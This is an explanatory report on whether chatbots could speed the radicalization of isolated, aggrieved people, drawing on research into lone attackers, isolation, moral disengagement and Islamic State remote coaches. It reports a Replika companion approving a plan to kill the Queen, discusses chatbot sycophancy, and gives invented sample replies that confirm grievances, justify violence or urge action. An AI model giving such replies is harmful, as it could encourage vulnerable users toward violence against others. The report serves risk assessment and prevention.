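# Chatbots and the radicalization of isolated people

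## Basic facts about radicalization, lone attackers and chatbots

Radicalization is the process by which a person comes to accept, and sometimes use, violence for a political or ideological cause. Researchers have mostly studied human influences on it, such as friends, relatives, preachers, militant groups and strangers on internet forums. Chatbots, programs that converse in ordinary language, may be a new influence. Hundreds of millions of people use them, including some who are lonely or angry, and researchers have begun to ask whether long conversations with a chatbot can speed an isolated, aggrieved person's move toward political violence.

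Lone individuals completed about a dozen terrorist attacks in the European Union in 2025, while about half of American adults use chatbots. Many future attackers will therefore have used a chatbot, whether or not it influenced them, just as they will have used a search engine. Almost no one who vents political anger to a chatbot will ever hurt anyone, so a system that tries to identify dangerous users will tend to flag a great many harmless ones.

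Conversations with chatbots are also private. Other members, researchers and police can read a post on a public forum, but usually only the user and the company that runs the service can read a chat. *Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan, 2026), a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, acknowledges that there is little data on how conversations about extremist topics relate to what people then do.

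### Radical opinions and violent acts

The word "radicalization" became the standard term after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when American security officials wanted to know what happens to people before they carry out an attack, hoping to prevent the next one. *Understanding Political Radicalization* (McCauley and Moskalenko, 2017) reviews the theories that followed. Several of them describe a fixed series of stages. In Moghaddam's "staircase to terrorism" of 2005, for example, a person must pass through each stage to reach the next. The person starts from a sense of injustice, grows angry at whoever seems responsible, comes to see terrorism as justified, joins a terrorist group and finally learns to see enemy civilians as less than human.

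The staircase model puts approving of terrorism and taking part in it on neighbouring steps, which critics thought badly misleading. The psychologist John Horgan complained in 2012 that rooting out radical belief had become a substitute for preventing terrorism, although few people with radical beliefs do anything illegal and some violent people hold no radical beliefs. McCauley and Moskalenko, psychologists at Bryn Mawr College, responded by splitting radicalization into two scales, which they picture as pyramids with fewer people at each higher level.

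| Level | Opinion pyramid | Action pyramid |
|---|---|---|
| Top | Feels a personal moral duty to take up violence for the cause | Takes illegal action that targets civilians |
| Third | Justifies violence for the cause | Takes illegal action |
| Second | Believes in the cause but does not justify violence | Takes legal political action |
| Base | Does not care about the cause | Does nothing for it |

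People can skip levels in either pyramid, going up or down, and someone high in one is not necessarily high in the other.

The main support for the model is a comparison of headcounts. McCauley and Moskalenko cite polls in which at least 5 percent of Muslims in the United States and Britain said suicide bombing of civilians in defence of Islam was often or sometimes justified. They project this to about 50,000 adults in each country, whereas perhaps hundreds had taken part in jihadist action. They base their much-repeated figure that 99 percent of people with radical ideas never act on them on this comparison. In ProSocial World's *Extremist violence has its roots in morality not ideology*, McCauley gives a different estimate for the United States, of about 100,000 people who justify such attacks and fewer than a thousand who count as security threats.

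These ratios are rough. They compare survey answers with estimates of known or suspected militants, they cover only one ideology, and nobody followed the survey's respondents to see what they did. The two estimates for the United States differ by a factor of two. But the gap is so wide that large errors would hardly change the conclusion. If anything, 99 percent is too low for the purposes of this report, because many people who count as security threats will never carry out an attack. A similar gap exists for other extreme acts. McCauley and Moskalenko cite surveys in which about 45 percent of college students reported suicidal thoughts and 5 percent had ever attempted suicide.

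People can also take radical action without holding radical opinions. Some join a violent group out of love for a friend, or for status, revenge or escape from their own problems, and take up its ideology afterwards. A 2010 study compared 58 terrorists inspired by al-Qaeda with 28 Muslim radicals who had not turned to violence. Strong political feeling did little to distinguish the two groups, since both distrusted the government and hated its foreign policy. Many in both groups had also gone through some kind of identity crisis. The non-violent radicals were more likely to have joined political protests, studied at university and held a job.

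The distinction matters for reading research on chatbots because researchers define radicalization differently. Dukić and colleagues say people are radicalized when they adopt extremist ideologies or conspiracy theories, and that only some go on to support violence. By that definition, a chatbot could help radicalize someone who never supports or commits violence. An experiment that finds a shift in opinion has measured movement in the first pyramid, and any conclusion about the second requires further evidence.

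### Lone attackers

A lone attacker carries out an attack alone and without direction from a group, though many have had contact with others who share their views. They typically have a grievance, meaning they blame someone for what they feel is a personal or political injustice.

McCauley and Moskalenko admit that lone attackers may be an exception to their model. Because no group draws these attackers in, their radical opinions can appear to have led straight to radical action. McCauley and Moskalenko reply that such attackers are rare and that many have other motives besides ideology. Lone attackers are still the important case for anyone interested in chatbots, because they have no companions in their cause and a chatbot might fill that role.

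Europol's *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report 2026* (2026) gives the most recent official count for Europe. Member states reported 45 terrorist attacks in 2025, of which 22 were completed, 3 failed and the authorities foiled 20. The completed attacks killed six people. Lone actors carried out 12 of the completed attacks, nine of them with a blade. The EU has about 450 million inhabitants, so there was roughly one completed lone attack for every 37 million people. In 2024, there were 34 completed attacks and five deaths.

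The number of attacks counted as terrorism depends on each country's law. Under the EU's directive, a terrorist offence is a serious crime that aims to seriously intimidate a population, coerce a government or international organisation, or destabilise a country's basic structures. A stabbing by someone with muddled hatreds may be recorded as an ordinary crime, and Europol reports that attackers with fluid or incoherent worldviews featured prominently in 2025. So the true number of attacks with some political motive is probably higher. Even if it were several times higher, it would still be tiny compared with the number of people who hold extreme views.

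### How a chatbot works and why it adapts to its user

Older chatbots chose from a stock of prepared answers. Current ones run on a large language model, a statistical model that generates plausible next words. Developers first train the model on an enormous quantity of text. The model predicts the next word of a passage, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the real next word a little more probable. After a vast number of repetitions, the model can continue almost any kind of text in a fitting style. Developers then train it on examples of good conversation. People, or other models standing in for them, also compare possible replies, and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. A chatbot's tendency to refuse certain requests comes from this later training, as does much of its politeness.

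This design makes chatbots adapt to their users. The model's input for each reply includes the earlier conversation, up to a length limit, so the user's vocabulary, complaints and assumptions all affect which words come next. Many services also store facts from past conversations and use them in later ones. The developer, and often the user, can write instructions that give the chatbot a name and a personality. Because people tend to prefer agreeable replies, training on their ratings can also produce sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of truth or good advice. All of this can happen without anyone at the company wanting a user to become more extreme. Dukić and colleagues expect harmful replies from mainstream chatbots to come mostly from weak safeguards and failures in training or deployment.

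Users also tend to ascribe empathy or motives to programs. This is known as the ELIZA effect, after an early and very simple chatbot. In 1966 computer scientists at MIT noticed that most people who used ELIZA spoke about it as though it were sentient. ICCT's *The Radicalization (and Counter-radicalization) Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, an analysis from a counter-terrorism research centre in The Hague, treats this effect as central to the problem. It argues that programs that unintentionally speed up the radicalization of vulnerable people are a likelier threat than the AI-made propaganda that gets most of the attention, and that the authorities would find such exchanges hard to detect or interrupt. This is a forecast based largely on one case and on general reasoning about lonely users, and it does not measure how often chatbots contribute to radicalization.

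Dukić and colleagues use the term "closed-loop conversation" for a long private exchange with a chatbot in which nobody else can object. In a group of friends, or even on an extremist forum, somebody may disagree or change the subject. Leakage means telling a third party, before an attack, of the intent to commit it. It is useful to investigators because the third party, such as a friend, may become alarmed and call the police. When a person confides only in a chatbot, nobody who would ordinarily pass on the warning hears it, unless the company is monitoring the conversation.

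### The kinds of chatbot and how many people use them

People use general-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, for everyday tasks from web searches to office work. An AI companion is a chatbot designed to act as a friend or partner over a long period. Replika is a well-known example, and Dukić and colleagues put the number of such services at more than 100. Fringe chatbots have few safeguards or are deliberately set up to promote an ideology. Dukić and colleagues examined one such chatbot, Arya, which belongs to the platform Gab.

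The distinction between general-purpose chatbots and companion chatbots is fading. General-purpose chatbots now offer memory and adjustable personalities. Many people already treat them as companions, whether or not the developer intended it, so a lonely user does not need a special app.

General-purpose chatbots have by far the largest audience. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reported that the company had 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. The number of separate people may be lower. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* explains that a method OpenAI's researchers described in 2025 could count one person several times if they had several accounts or visited from different devices without logging in. It is unclear whether the company still uses this method.

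*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults in February 2026. About half used chatbots and about a quarter used them daily, including 4 percent who did so almost constantly. ChatGPT was the most widely used, by 44 percent of adults, while one in ten or fewer used Character.ai, a service popular for conversation with invented characters. In the same survey, 42 percent of adults used chatbots to search for information, 10 percent for emotional support or advice, and 4 percent for companionship (Pew Research Center, *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, 2026). Among adults under 30, one in five sought emotional support from chatbots (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026).

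Four percent of American adults is roughly 10 million people. The true share may be higher, because some people may be reluctant to admit to using a chatbot for company. Using a chatbot this way does not show that someone is isolated, and few of these users can be dangerous, given how rare attacks are.

The size of these audiences affects which kind of chatbot is more worrying. A fringe chatbot may produce much worse replies, but its users have often gone looking for them. Dukić and colleagues cite a 2023 report by Britain's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, which suggested that mainstream models may pose the greater risk because they are so accessible and so much a part of daily life. That seems plausible as far as exposure goes, but it doesn't establish how often a mainstream chatbot's replies are harmful or whether they change anyone.

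### Practical help, encouragement and belief change

Suppose a man believes that a government ministry has ruined him. A chatbot gives him practical help if it provides information that would make an attack on the ministry easier. It encourages him if it calls him brave when he mentions that he is thinking of violence. And if it agrees for weeks that the ministry is deliberately destroying people like him, it may change or harden his beliefs, even if violence never comes up.

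Official reports are most informative about practical help and propaganda. Europol describes extremists who used chatbots to spread propaganda and boost recruitment, and others who used AI applications for preliminary research before attacks. Practical help can matter a great deal. McCauley and Moskalenko suggest that means and opportunity may explain better than motivation why so few people with radical opinions ever act. Their example is Humam al-Balawi, who wrote fierce jihadist posts online for months but did not act until Jordanian intelligence sent him to Pakistan. He then bombed a CIA base in Afghanistan. But in most of the completed lone attacks in the EU in 2025, the attacker used a blade, which takes little instruction. In such attacks, what moves the person to act probably matters more than technical knowledge.

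This report covers encouragement and belief change, and discusses practical help only to distinguish it from them. Belief change belongs to the opinion pyramid. Encouragement concerns the much rarer step from opinion to action, and could in principle affect someone with hardly any ideology. In research on human contacts, an encourager is someone who, in conversation, approves of, justifies or urges another person's violence. A chatbot can also say such things, as a Replika companion did in 2021 when it replied approvingly to a young man who planned to kill Queen Elizabeth II. That doesn't establish whether a chatbot's words have the same effect as a human encourager's.

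Dukić and colleagues describe several situations in which a user might encounter extremist ideas in a chat. Some users come across them by accident while exploring a political topic, and others want confirmation of something they already believe. A few may look for reassurance or justification while considering violence. The main concern is that a chatbot might change the beliefs of users in the first two groups and encourage those in the last group to act.

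The three effects also call for different safeguards. A company can often recognise practical help in a single reply and train its model to refuse. Encouragement may be just as easy to recognise, or recognising it may require knowing what the user disclosed an hour earlier. Belief change is the hardest to catch because it can build up over many replies that would each look harmless on their own.

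## Grievance, isolation and moral disengagement in people who attack alone

People who have to judge whether someone might turn violent, such as police officers, psychologists and reviewers at chatbot companies, would like a description of the typical lone attacker, but researchers have not found one. In *Bombing Alone*, Gill, Horgan and Deckert (2014) coded the backgrounds and prior behaviour of 119 people who had carried out or planned terrorist attacks alone, and found no uniform profile. According to a summary by The Forensic Panel, a forensic consultancy, only 40 percent were unemployed and 37 percent lived alone. Gill later argued that even if a profile existed, it would be of little use, because it would pick out far more people who have no political grievance. He advised looking at what people do rather than who they are.

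The attackers had more in common in how they behaved. Their attacks were rarely sudden or impulsive. They regularly took part in observable activities with a wider movement, pressure group or terrorist organisation, and other people generally knew something of their views or plans.

Grievance is the other recurring element. The literature review in *The role of grievance in fatal family violence* describes research that compared lone terrorists with assassins of public figures and school shooters and proposed perceived grievance as the common theme. An earlier study compared lone terrorists with people who had killed at schools or workplaces. It found that a crisis had often come shortly before the violence, whatever its type, and judged most of the differences between the offenders superficial. Whether a complaint sounds political therefore matters little to an assessor at first. A man who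 blames a ministry for his ruin may be in much the same position as one who blames his former employer. But a great many people have a grievance, and many of them have recently been through a crisis.

### The comparison-group problem

A study that contains only attackers can show how many of them had lost a job or fallen out with their families, but not whether that is unusual. If 40 percent of attackers had some trait and 40 percent of their neighbours had it too, the trait would be useless as a warning sign.

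*The Base Rate Study* (Clemmow, Schumann and colleagues, 2020) compared lone attackers with survey respondents. Its attacker dataset covered 125 people who had planned attacks in the United States, Europe or Australia between 1990 and 2015. The researchers turned the dataset's codebook into a questionnaire and gave it to 2,108 people aged 18 to 50 in Britain, the United States and western Europe, recruited through an online panel. About a third of the respondents answered the sensitive questions directly. The researchers asked the others only how many statements on a list applied to them. This indirect technique produced impossible results, including an estimate that minus 40 percent of people had dealt with extremists online, so the comparison uses only the direct answers.

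Ordinary misfortune was more common among the public than among the attackers. Respondents were more likely to report a death in the family, money problems, difficult relationships, or being ignored by someone important to them. They averaged 5.3 non-sensitive items of this kind in the past year, while the researchers could find an average of 3.2 for attackers in the build-up to an attack. The attackers more often had criminal convictions, a history of substance abuse, military experience, a diagnosed mental disorder, a recent job loss or visibly escalating anger. They also had much more exposure to extremism, averaging 2.7 indicators against 0.7 for the public.

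No single factor easily separated the attackers from the general sample, where some of the more alarming signs were not rare. Of the 706 people who answered directly, 12.8 percent had expressed a desire to hurt others, 19.6 percent had engaged with an extremist group's propaganda, 10.9 percent had interacted with extremists online and 4.3 percent held extremist views.

The respondents in this comparison described themselves, whereas the information on attackers came from court papers and news reports. The researchers counted anything missing from these sources as absent. Journalists seldom record that an attacker once had a promise broken, so the finding that attackers had less everyday stress may be an artefact. The differences are easier to believe where attackers scored higher despite these gaps, although courts and reporters look hard for some things, such as earlier convictions. The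 panel was also not representative of the public.

The answer also depends on the comparison group. *Who Commits Terrorism Alone?* (Schuurman and Carthy, 2023) compared 45 lone attackers with 58 people who had taken part in terrorism as group members, all of them right-wing extremists or jihadists from Europe, North America or Australia. The lone attackers had committed fewer previous crimes than the group members. So a criminal record distinguishes lone attackers from the public, but among terrorists it is associated with group membership. *Disaggregating Lone-actor Grievance-fuelled Violence* (Clemmow, Gill and colleagues, 2020) used mass murderers as the comparison, which helps to show what ideology adds. Schuurman and Carthy's review of that line of work reports that the two kinds of killer overlap considerably in background, and that the violent settings and stories each had been exposed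 to mattered more. To learn why a few people act on radical opinions while most do not, the right comparison is with radicals who stayed peaceful.

Even a well-chosen comparison group can't establish what caused an attack. If isolation is several times more common among attackers than among similar people who never attacked, it may have contributed to the violence. But the attackers may have dropped their friends because they were already absorbed in a cause, or mental illness may have produced both the isolation and the violence. Hindsight can also distort the record, because people who knew an attacker may remember odd behavior they would otherwise have forgotten. A study that followed people from before they radicalized would help, but at the EU's 2025 rate of completed lone attacks, researchers who followed a million people for ten years would most likely see none. Most work on lone attackers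 is therefore retrospective and relies on public records. *Reliability and Validity of Risk Assessment Tools for Violent Extremism*, a systematic review, ranks that design as the least robust of the three it accepts.

### What larger studies of radicalization add

Research on radicalization in general has much larger samples. *Cognitive and behavioral radicalization* (Wolfowicz, Litmanovitz and colleagues, 2021), a systematic review for the Campbell Collaboration, pooled 127 studies from 20 wealthy democracies, with about 350,000 participants, some counted more than once. The reviewers separated radical attitudes (approving of political violence), intentions (being willing to take part in it) and behaviour (having taken part in it). This roughly follows the two pyramids of McCauley and Moskalenko.

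They express each association as a correlation, *r*, which is 0 when two things are unrelated and 1 when one perfectly tracks the other. Squaring *r* gives the share of variation the two have in common, so a correlation of 0.1 corresponds to 1 percent and 0.3 to 9 percent.

| Factor | Attitudes | Intentions | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous imprisonment | – | – | 0.63 |
| Recent job loss | – | – | 0.37 |
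| Criminal record | 0.29 | – | 0.35 |
| Online contact with extremists | – | – | 0.31 |
| Radical attitudes | – | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| Justifying wrongdoing ("moral neutralization") | 0.32 | 0.36 | – |
| Belief that one's group is unfairly deprived | 0.16 | 0.36 | – |
| Anger | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.20 (not significant) |
| Sense of injustice | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Weak attachment to society | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
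| Few social contacts | 0.16 | – | – |
| Depression | 0.00 | – | – |

A dash means that the review has no pooled figure. Identity fusion, a feeling of being one with a group or cause, had the largest correlation with intentions, at 0.52. Obsessive passion, in which an activity consumes a person's life, came next at 0.50. Respect for the law had the strongest protective association with attitudes, at minus 0.55. Age, education, income and immigrant background had almost no relationship with radical attitudes, and hours spent online had a correlation of only 0.06.

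Injustice and anger had stronger links with willingness to act than with approval of violence. This fits the idea that grievance matters more for the second pyramid than for the first. However, the figures in each column come from different studies, so a difference between columns may partly reflect who took part and how researchers asked their questions. The figure for imprisonment pools only two results. "Behaviour" also covers acts well short of terrorism, often by members of groups, so none of these figures is specific to lone attackers.

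Wolfowicz and colleagues warn that their correlations do not show causes. Of the 206 samples, 186 came from studies that measured the risk factor and the outcome at the same time. Only nine were longitudinal, and little changed in those between the first and last measurements. The reviewers conclude that criminal and psychological factors deserve more weight in risk assessment than the demographic factors that researchers study most often. That seems sound, but a chatbot company will rarely know whether a user has been to prison. It may well be able to see anger, a sense of injustice or a justification for violence in what the user writes.

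### How isolated lone attackers are

Social isolation means having few relationships and little contact with others, while loneliness is the unhappy feeling of lacking company. A person can have either without the other. Nearly all the evidence on attackers concerns isolation, because outsiders can observe it.

About half of lone attackers seem to have been isolated. Sources described 53 percent of those in Gill and colleagues' sample as socially isolated. In *The psychological and behavioral effects of social isolation on mass shooters*, Lankford and Silva (2025) found that 56 of 123 people who committed public mass shootings in the United States between 2000 and 2024, or 46 percent, were socially isolated. Most of these shooters had no strong ideological interests. Schuurman and Carthy found that lone attackers were more isolated than members of terrorist groups by 0.95 standard deviations,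 which is conventionally considered a large difference. Acquaintances or other observers thought 62 percent of the lone attackers had poor social skills, compared with 23 percent of the group members.

These figures are compatible with attackers having had extremist contacts. In *End of the Lone Wolf*, Schuurman, Lindekilde and colleagues (2017) gathered 125 cases from western Europe and North America between 1978 and 2015, which they believe is nearly all of them. Most of the attackers had ties, online or in person, to people who shared their views, and these ties helped form and sustain their motivation. Often the ties were weak or had lapsed. Schuurman and colleagues therefore treat being alone as something that happens to a person during radicalization rather than a fixed trait. Brunon Kwiecien, whom Polish police arrested in 2012 on suspicion of planning to attack parliament, appears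 to have gone ahead alone only after he failed to recruit others. Mohammed Bouyeri, who murdered the Dutch filmmaker Theo van Gogh in 2004, had been a central figure in a jihadist group. Others were too awkward or too unwell for a group to keep them, or thought too highly of themselves to work with anyone. An assessor would do well to ask whether someone has recently lost friends or left a movement, as well as how many friends they have now.

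Isolation nevertheless predicts very little by itself. If 53 percent of the people behind the EU's 12 completed lone attacks in 2025 were isolated, there were about six isolated attackers. If one in ten of the EU's 450 million inhabitants is isolated, a figure chosen only for illustration, that is about one attacker for every seven million isolated people. The correlations in the Campbell review also suggest a weak link. Having few social contacts had a correlation of 0.16 with radical attitudes, and weak attachment to society had a correlation of 0.11 with radical behaviour, which explains about 1 percent of the variation in that behaviour.

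Isolation may matter more for its effect on people already in difficulty. Lankford and Silva compared isolated mass shooters with the rest. Half of the isolated shooters were known to hold prejudices, against 28 percent of the others, and half had been interested in earlier mass killings, against 25 percent. They were also more likely to have mental health problems (93 percent against 60) and to have been suicidal, and they killed more people, 9.5 on average against 6.5. They were not clearly more ideological, since the differences in extreme ideological interests and in membership of hate groups or chat rooms were small enough to be chance. Lankford and Silva propose, in a model they describe as untested, that some isolated people cope by turning to prejudice or fantasies of fame, and that this can start them toward violence. Because everyone in their data was a killer, the study can't show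 that isolation makes anyone more likely to kill.

Experiments come closer to showing cause and effect, though for much milder outcomes. Many use Cyberball, a computer game in which the participant tosses a ball with what appear to be other players. In one version, the program soon stops throwing the ball to the participant. The psychologists Andrew Hales and Kipling Williams reported in 2018 that people excluded this way expressed more openness to extreme groups than people who were included. Emma Renström, Hanna Bäck and Holly Knapton reported in 2020 that exclusion made people more receptive to a radical group mainly when they were unusually sensitive to rejection.

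Because participants were excluded at random, the exclusion itself must have produced the difference. But the snub was brief, and participants only stated an attitude or a willingness. Years of isolation may have different effects, and many excluded people will withdraw or look for ordinary company. The experiments make it plausible that rejection leaves some people more willing to accept anyone who offers to take them in. For those people, the risk would depend heavily on who makes the offer.

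### Eight ways of excusing violence

Most people with a grievance would still feel horror or shame at the thought of injuring someone over it. The psychologist Albert Bandura argued that people refrain from cruelty largely because they expect to condemn themselves for it, and that they can switch off this self-reproach without giving up their moral standards. He called this moral disengagement and described eight mechanisms. The sentences below are invented examples of what the man who believes a ministry has ruined him might type to a chatbot.

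The first three mechanisms change how the act itself looks.

- Moral justification presents the harm as serving a worthy purpose. "Somebody has to protect the families that place is destroying."
- Euphemistic labelling uses mild or technical words for violence. "That office needs a clean-out."
- Advantageous comparison sets the act beside something worse. "Anything I did would be nothing next to what they've done to thousands of us."

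The next two weaken the person's sense of being responsible.

- Displacement of responsibility transfers it to an authority. "I'd only be doing what the movement has been telling us to do."
- Diffusion of responsibility spreads it over many people. "Everyone in the forum wants this, so it isn't really on any one of us."

Another mechanism concerns the damage.

- Disregarding or distorting the consequences plays down the harm or avoids thinking about it. "They'd all be back at their desks in a week."

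The last two change how the person sees the victims.

- Dehumanization denies them human qualities. "Those aren't people in there, they're parasites."
- Attribution of blame makes them the cause of their own suffering. "They brought it on themselves the day they stopped my payments."

Displacement and diffusion of responsibility are easier for a member of a group, who has leaders to obey and comrades to share the blame. A lone attacker has to find substitutes for these, such as a movement he follows online, but he can use the other six mechanisms of moral disengagement without companions.

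The best statistical support for Bandura's account comes from the Campbell review's figures for moral neutralization, a closely related idea from criminology. Its correlations of 0.32 with attitudes and 0.36 with intentions are among the larger ones in the review. However, these figures cover justifications for many kinds of misconduct, including drug use, and the review has no pooled figure for behaviour. Dehumanization has a higher correlation with attitudes, 0.43, but this comes from just 394 people, and the true value could lie between 0.01 and 0.72. It is also unclear whether people talk themselves into violence with such arguments or decide on violence first and find the arguments afterwards.

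People use the same mechanisms every day to excuse cheating on their taxes or being cruel to a former partner, so a single justification of this kind in a chat means little. An assessor would have more reason for concern if the user's justifications had moved from violence in general to something the user might do, and from an institution to particular people who work there. A recent job loss, a history of violence or contact with extremists would also matter. Clemmow and colleagues found that lone attackers had more of the sensitive indicators on average than the public did, which supports judging the signs together. Their study doesn't provide a score at which a person becomes dangerous, and they caution that the presence of an indicator is not enough, because an assessor also has to work out what part it plays in the particular case.

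## What encouragement from another person adds

Most lone attackers had some contact with people who shared their views. Those people may have pushed them toward violence, or the attackers may have sought them out because they were already moving toward it. If encouragement from other people adds little, there is less reason to fear encouragement from a chatbot.

### Enablers

For *Lone Wolf Terrorism in America*, Hamm and Spaaij (2015) gathered all 98 known cases of lone-attacker terrorism in the United States between 1940 and 2013 and looked for "enablers" in them. A direct enabler unwittingly helps with an attack, for instance by doing a task that makes it possible. An indirect enabler inspires the attacker or encourages terrorism by example. Of the 38 attackers before 11 September 2001, 57 percent had an enabler, compared with 67 percent of the 45 later attackers whom Hamm and Spaaij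 counted as authentic. The rise would disappear if they had classified four or five of the later attackers differently.

Nearly all of this enabling was indirect. The jihadists' most frequent enablers after 2001 were Osama bin Laden and the preacher Anwar al-Awlaki. For white supremacists and anti-government extremists, they were William Pierce, a neo-Nazi leader and novelist, and the internet broadcaster Alex Jones. Al-Awlaki exchanged emails with some of his Western followers, but few of the attackers can have known any of these men personally. So the 67 percent mostly reflects sermons, books and broadcasts, and provides little information about encouragers who talked with an attacker.

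The way Hamm and Spaaij chose their cases also made such encouragers hard to find. They defined a lone attacker as someone who acts without a leader's direct influence, which rules out anyone a militant coached closely. They also set aside 15 of the 60 cases after 2001, in which police informants or undercover agents were involved. Those are the cases in which the suspect most clearly had somebody to talk to about the plan.

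There is no comparison group either. Huge audiences have listened to Jones without hurting anyone, and Hamm and Spaaij note that enablers are also common among members of terrorist groups. A third of the later attackers had no known enabler, so having one does not seem to be necessary. In two detailed case studies, Hamm and Spaaij gave other influences more weight. One man's anger over American soldiers' abuse of Muslims peaked in a single event that outweighed every other influence. Contact with online sympathizers strengthened the other man's paranoid beliefs, but the most important turning point was his discharge from the military.

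### The Islamic State's remote coaches

Court records from the mid-2010s give a much closer view of encouragement in conversation. Members of the Islamic State in Syria and elsewhere used Twitter and encrypted messaging apps to talk privately with sympathizers in the West, whom they had usually never met. *The Threat to the United States from the Islamic State's Virtual Entrepreneurs* (Hughes and Meleagrou-Hitchens, 2017) found such contact in at least eight of the 38 plots and attacks that the group inspired in the United States between March 2014 and March 2017. It cites a study by Petter Nesser and colleagues that found online instruction in 19 of 38 plots in Europe.

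Three coaches recur in the American cases. Junaid Hussain was a British former hacker who had moved to Syria. Abu Sa'ad al-Sudani recruited for the Islamic State and planned attacks abroad. Mohamed Abdullahi Hassan, known as Miski, was a Somali-American who had gone to fight in Somalia.

In two cases a coach seems to have changed what the person meant to do. Munir Abdulkader of Ohio wanted to travel to Syria, but Hussain steered him toward an attack at home and suggested targets. Emanuel Lutchman of New York hoped to go to Libya. Al-Sudani told him he first had to prove himself with an attack in the United States, proposed New Year's Eve, and promised to vouch for him afterwards.

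Elton Simpson of Arizona asked Miski to have a dream interpreted, and Miski replied that the virgins of paradise were eagerly waiting for him. When Simpson complained publicly about a contest in Garland, Texas, for drawings of the Prophet Muhammad, Miski reposted the complaint and called on Americans to attack the event. Simpson and an accomplice attacked it a week later. The director of the FBI said that one of the gunmen had exchanged 109 encrypted messages with a terrorist overseas on the day of the attack, but investigators could not read them.

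None of the eight coached plots killed its intended victims. Only the Garland attack went ahead as planned, and both gunmen died before they could get inside. In two other plots, the suspects tried to attack officers with knives when the FBI closed in, as Hussain had told them to. The authorities stopped the other five by making arrests. Lutchman's three accomplices all worked for the FBI, and so did the man al-Sudani introduced to another recruit, Mohamed Jalloh.

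Coaches had more success in Europe. Hughes and Meleagrou-Hitchens report that investigators linked one coach, Rachid Kassim, to at least two French plots that at first looked like the work of unaided individuals. So some attackers whom researchers recorded as acting without outside encouragement may have had an encourager nobody discovered.

It is difficult to say how many of these people would have attempted violence anyway. Several looked for a coach themselves. Lutchman found al-Sudani's contact details in an Islamic State document, and Abdulkader approached Hussain. Simpson had tried to join a militant group in Somalia in 2009, years before he spoke to Miski about Garland. The coaches also failed with at least one man, Abdul Raheem Ali-Skelton of Minnesota, who refused when Hussain and a colleague asked him to carry out an attack. Prosecutors charged him only because he later lied about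 the contact, so others who ignored such a request may never have been noticed.

### Six things an encourager can do

The messages in these cases did five things for the person who received them. Research on the settings where radicalization happens supports adding a sixth, separation from people who would object. Schumann and colleagues note in *Distinct patterns of incidental exposure to and active selection of radicalizing information* (2024) that people are likely to encounter radicalizing messages where they can meet the senders without interference.

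| Function | Example from the coached plots |
|---|---|
| Confirming the grievance | Miski reposted Simpson's complaint about the Garland contest |
| Justifying violence | Hussain told a New York man that his friend could rightly die while attacking police |
| Giving the person a heroic identity | Miski told Simpson that the virgins of paradise were waiting for him |
| Urging action or setting a time | Al-Sudani told Lutchman to attack on New Year's Eve |
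| Giving practical help | Al-Sudani arranged for Jalloh to receive $700 |
| Cutting the person off from dissenters | No clear example |

An assessor can use the same list to read a chat. Suppose the man who believes that a ministry has ruined him describes his case to a chatbot. The reply "They destroyed you on purpose" would confirm his grievance, "someone has to stop them" would begin to justify violence, and "people will remember you as the one who stood up" would offer him a heroic role. "What are you waiting for?" would urge him to act. The chatbot may also cut him off from his sister's objections, even without telling him to avoid her, because he now talks to it at night instead of to her.

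Of the six, urging action is most closely tied to what people then did. It is the only one that visibly changed a plan, in the cases of Abdulkader and Lutchman. Miski also publicly called for an attack a week before Simpson carried one out. Justifying violence probably comes next. The New York man had asked Hussain whether his friend's attack was permissible, which suggests that the two wanted permission before going further. Surveys also link such excuses, which are part of moral disengagement, to a willingness to use violence.

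The evidence for the other effects of encouragement is weaker. Friends confirm each other's grievances every day, usually with no bad result. A heroic identity clearly appealed to Simpson, but nobody knows whether he would have stayed at home without it. Practical help achieved little in these American plots, and the contact al-Sudani gave Jalloh was an informant.

This ranking is an inference from a handful of cases. Hughes and Meleagrou-Hitchens did not compare the functions. Encouragers tend to urge action late, when the other person is already close to acting, which may make urging seem more powerful than it is. A chatbot that only confirmed a grievance might also do harm over months, and that harm would not appear in court records.

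Part of a coach's influence came from his standing in the jihadist movement. Followers treated Hussain and al-Sudani as leaders and asked for their blessing, much as earlier jihadists had asked sheikhs for religious rulings. Hughes and Meleagrou-Hitchens suspect that such men would lose credibility if they worked from outside jihadist territory. A chatbot cannot draw on membership of a movement or a reputation among its fighters. Its authority would have to come from something else, such as a user's belief that it is wise or impartial, and the coaching cases don't show how well that would work.

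### People who object

Friends and relatives often have a chance to object. Of the post-2001 attackers in Hamm and Spaaij's study, 76 percent announced their intent in some form beforehand, and the people who heard it included relatives, friends and therapists.

Some relatives called the police. In North Carolina, Justin Sullivan's father called the emergency line in 2015 after his son destroyed Buddha statues and other religious objects. Sullivan was in touch with Hussain and wanted to kill large numbers of people, and the FBI arrested him that June. In 2013 Paul Ciancia's father called the police because a text message suggested his son was about to kill himself. Officers reached Ciancia's flat about 45 minutes after he had begun shooting at Los Angeles airport. Neither case shows a relative changing an attacker's mind.

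Cases in which someone talks a person out of an attack are bound to be scarce in the records. If a sister dissuades her brother, there is no crime, and his name never enters a database of attackers. The same databases do record people who encouraged those who went ahead. Anyone who reads only attackers' histories will therefore underestimate how often ordinary disagreement works.

Surveys avoid this problem to some extent. Zych and Nasaescu (2022), in *Is radicalization a family issue?*, pooled 33 studies with 148,081 participants. They report each association as *z*, which at these sizes is almost the same as a correlation. Radicalization was more strongly associated with having extremist relatives (0.26) than with family conflict (0.11). High family commitment was protective, but its association was weaker still (−0.06) and corresponds to less than half a percent of the variation.

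However, the pooled studies measured features of family life, and a close, committed family may keep quiet about a son's opinions, or even share them, rather than argue. Zych and Nasaescu cite interviews in which parents often lacked any strategy for dealing with a child's radical ideology. The pooled studies also could not establish causes, and most had a high risk of bias. Zych and Nasaescu also searched for evaluations of programmes that work through families, but found none that met their standards.

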